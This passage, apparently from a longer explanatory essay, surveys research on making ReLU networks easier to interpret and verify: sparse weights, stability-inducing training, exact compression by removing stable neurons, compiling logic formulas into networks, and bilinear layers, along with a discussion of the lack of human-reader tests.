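Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and have not yet kept circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a program that translates between their internal values. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar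 test on another task had a weaker effect.

The researchers acknowledge that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", and another of their measures gave the opposite result. They replaced each value in a circuit with a switch between two settings, which would make the circuit easier to describe, and measured how much performance suffered. Among models of the same total size, performance generally suffered less when more of the weights were nonzero.

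The neurons in these models use GELU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU, so the results are only indirect evidence about ReLU networks.

Some of the benefits should carry over, because sparse weights shorten a trace regardless of the nonlinearity. If every neuron and output in the aircraft-sized network had only four incoming weights, tracing one input would take 1,220 multiplications instead of 13,000. Whether each neuron is on would also depend on only four values from the previous layer. But nobody has shown that such a sparse network could do the same job.

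### Training ReLUs not to switch

Sparse weights also make ReLU networks easier to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained digit-recognition networks to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel. A verifier given an hour for each picture could prove that the answer was correct and stable for only 19 of the first 100 test pictures.

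The researchers then trained a network of the same shape with a penalty on the total size of its weights, and set the smallest weights to zero. The verifier succeeded on 89% of all 10,000 test pictures with only two minutes per picture. The network's ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

Their next target was unstable ReLUs. During training, a program calculates a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's total over all the allowed changes to a picture. It then adds a multiple of

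−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the error that training tries to reduce. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. If l and u have opposite signs, their product is negative and the added term is larger, so training favours weights that put both bounds on the same side of zero.

In the exclusive-or network on the unit square, the bounds for h1 are 0 and 2, so its term is −tanh(1), or about −0.76. The bounds for h2 are −1 and 1, so its term is −tanh(0) = 0. Training would therefore push h2 towards being always on or always off. If h2 became either, the network could no longer compute exclusive-or.

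A network needs some ReLUs to switch, but apparently not as many as ordinary training produces. In one comparison, Xiao and colleagues changed only how much this term counted. The network trained with the term had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the one trained without it and was 65 times faster to verify, but it was one percentage point less accurate. Giving the term less influence made verification 4 to 13 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

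Ordinary accuracy fell much more on colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. With changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, it dropped from 51% to 40%, while the share of pictures with a successful proof rose from 7% to 20%. The new network also withstood a standard attack on fewer pictures, 27% compared with 31%. It was therefore easier to prove things about, but probably not more robust.

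### Removing ReLUs that never switch

A ReLU that stays on for small changes to one picture may switch off for a different picture. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, look for ReLUs that either stay on or stay off for every valid input. For digit recognition, the valid inputs are all pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, including random static.

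A program can delete a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing. A neuron that is always on just computes a weighted sum, so a program can sometimes merge it with others. Suppose two such neurons output s and 2s + 1, and a neuron in the next layer weights them by 3 and 1. That neuron receives 3s + (2s + 1) = 5s + 1, so the program can delete the second neuron, change the first weight to 5 and add 1 to the bias. The network's output stays the same for every valid input.

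Finding these neurons is the hard part, because the program has to prove that each one stays on or stays off for every valid input. The program first runs the training pictures through the network and rules out every neuron that is on for some and off for others. A mixed-integer solver then searches for inputs that put the remaining neurons into a state they have not yet shown. Once it proves that no such input exists, the neurons that are left are stable. On digit networks, this method was typically 83 times faster than an earlier one.

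When Serra and colleagues trained sufficiently large digit networks with a penalty on the weights, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections. These networks were as accurate as ones trained without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, they could remove up to 56% of the connections. Without the penalty, they could remove almost nothing. Their largest networks had two hidden layers of 800 neurons or five of 100, and many runs on these networks reached the three-hour limit.

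The size of a weight was a poor guide to whether it mattered. Some removable connections had weights so large that deleting the smallest weights first would have left them in place until 99% of the network was gone. A reader who skipped the small weights could therefore spend much of their effort on connections that never affect the output.

### Does easier verification help a reader?

Removing neurons without changing the function a network computes makes the network quicker to trace. A digit network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 neurons and 10 outputs takes 477,600 multiplications. Removing 40% of its connections would leave about 287,000, still far too many to do by hand. The linear formulas wouldn't change, because the function is the same. A reader would have fewer conditions to check before using a formula, but the removed neurons never created a border among valid inputs.

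Xiao and colleagues' method could help more with "what if" questions. If no ReLU can switch when the pixels of a picture change by up to 0.1, one formula gives the exact result of every such change. A reader would still need software to work out the formula's 784 coefficients, and might need another formula for the next picture.

Neither method gives neurons recognisable roles. Removing every switch would leave a weighted sum, which is trivial to verify but can still be hard for people to predict, as the apartment-price experiment showed. A verifier can handle hundreds of coefficients much more easily than a person can, so verification speed is a poor measure of how readable a network is.

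### Compiling a network from a logic formula

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) instead restricts the task to learning yes-or-no functions of inputs that are all 0 or 1. Its method, MACCHIATO, first learns a logic formula from examples and then converts the formula into a ReLU network, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the neurons do.

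Learning the formula takes several stages:

1. The program estimates how much each input matters by finding pairs of examples that differ only in that input and counting how often their answers differ.
2. It selects a few of the most influential inputs, groups the examples that agree on them, and takes the majority answer in each group.
3. Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, turns these answers into a compact formula made of "ands" joined by "or".
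4. The next stage learns a formula for the remaining errors. Combining it with the earlier result by exclusive-or flips the answer wherever the new formula gives 1.

Small groups of ReLUs then reproduce each logical operation. If r inputs add up to s, they are:

- not a: ReLU(1 − a)
- and: ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r)
- or: ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)
- exclusive-or of two inputs: ReLU(ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1))

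The last of these is the familiar exclusive-or network with an extra ReLU on its output. When all three inputs are 1, "and" gives ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1, and if one of them is 0, it gives 0.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the finished network agrees with the learned formula on every input made of 0s and 1s. The network has five layers after the input, however many stages there were. The proof comes with a list of which ReLUs carry out which operation, which they call the interpretability certificate.

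The certificate doesn't guarantee that the formula is right. A separate theorem limits the error on new inputs, and quadrupling the number of examples halves that limit. The theorem assumes that the program identifies the right inputs at every stage and that the remaining errors depend on only a few of them. Its proof also uses new examples at each stage, but the program in the experiments reuses the same ones.

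The experiments compared the compiled networks with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth and hidden-layer widths, using randomly generated functions:

| Inputs that matter | Training examples | Inputs allowed per stage | Compiled network's accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 8 of 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% |
| 8 of 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
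| 8 of 20 | all 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% | 100% |

The compiled network did best when each stage could use all the inputs that mattered. In the last row, the program was given every possible input and still got 8% of the answers wrong, presumably because each stage could use only six of the eight relevant inputs. The method therefore gives a readable construction, but its accuracy depends heavily on how well the task suits it.

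The logical meaning doesn't hold for any other inputs. At (0.6, 0.7), the exclusive-or network outputs 0.7, which is neither yes nor no. Further training can also change the ReLUs so that they no longer match the formula. Ghoukasian and Kratsios don't know what should replace "and" and "or" in tasks whose inputs are ordinary measurements.

A certified network could also be hard to follow in practice. The experiments allowed up to 20 formulas in a row, each of which could flip the previous answer. Even a short description of every part doesn't make questions about all inputs easy to answer, as the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula showed.

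### Replacing the ReLU with a product

Researchers can also replace the ReLU instead of restricting the weights or the task. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), interpretability researchers had long treated layers with nonlinear activation functions as impossible to break down because of those functions. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies bilinear layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs.

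One bilinear neuron can compute exclusive-or. If both its weighted sums are x1 − x2, its output is

(x1 − x2)² = x1² − 2·x1·x2 + x2²,

which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 when the inputs are equal. For other inputs it differs from the ReLU version. At (0.6, 0.7), it gives 0.01 instead of 0.7.

The expanded formula applies to every input, so a reader has no activation patterns or borders to keep track of. Expanding also removes some of the arbitrariness in the weights. Multiplying one weighted sum by 2.5 and the other by 0.4 would change all four weights, but a reader who multiplied them out would get the same formula.

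The formula is much longer when there are more inputs. With 784 inputs, each output has 307,720 coefficients, one for every square and every pair. Pearce and colleagues shorten it with eigendecomposition, which rewrites each output as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern of weights over the inputs, and v·x measures how well the input matches it. The number λ determines how strongly that match raises or lowers the output. Exclusive-or needs only one term, with λ = 2 and v = (1, −1)/√2.

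The rewriting is exact if it includes every term, but it helps a reader only if a few terms account for most of the output. This was true of the digit networks that Pearce and colleagues trained, where keeping only a handful of terms for each digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest patterns responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part. The patterns that counted against a 5 were harder to interpret.

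In another test, a network was trained to detect whether a picture resembled either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. Other researchers had worked out this rule from a conventional network, but they needed several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its strongest pattern showed the image of the 1. Their method needs a bilinear network, so it would not have worked on the conventional one.

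The patterns were clear partly because the training pictures contained random noise. Without it, the patterns concentrated on stray pixels near the edges. A bilinear layer lets a reader multiply out the weights, but training still has to produce suitable ones.

Depth also remains a problem. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, and ten can produce products of 1,024 inputs. Pearce and colleagues therefore analysed language models with 6 to 16 layers one layer at a time and relied on features from sparse autoencoders. When a feature was present, their approximation using just one pattern had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's strength, which would explain less than half of the variation.

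Pearce and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Shazeer in which bilinear layers modelled language better than ReLU layers and almost as well as a popular alternative. A nonlinear layer can therefore perform well without a separate formula for each activation pattern. This suggests that switching between formulas, rather than nonlinearity in general, makes an individual ReLU layer hard to read from its weights. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had asked people to interpret matched ReLU and bilinear networks.

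### Nobody has tested these networks on readers

None of the main experiments on these methods tested whether outside readers could follow a network. Xiao and colleagues timed a verifier, and Serra and colleagues counted the neurons and connections they could remove. Gao and colleagues also counted connections, and they interpreted three circuits themselves. Pearce and colleagues judged for themselves whether the patterns looked meaningful.

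Ghoukasian and Kratsios based their choice of logical operations partly on psychological research. They cite evidence that "and" is basic to everyday reasoning and that people often understand "or" as exclusive, as when someone offers coffee or tea. This research supports the choice of each operation, but people might still struggle with 20 formulas combined by exclusive-or.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run with small networks. Researchers could give one group of people an original network and another group the version that Serra and colleagues' method produces, then ask both groups to trace inputs and predict the effects of changes. Both versions compute the same function for all valid inputs, so any difference in performance would come from the number of neurons and connections and how the weights are arranged.
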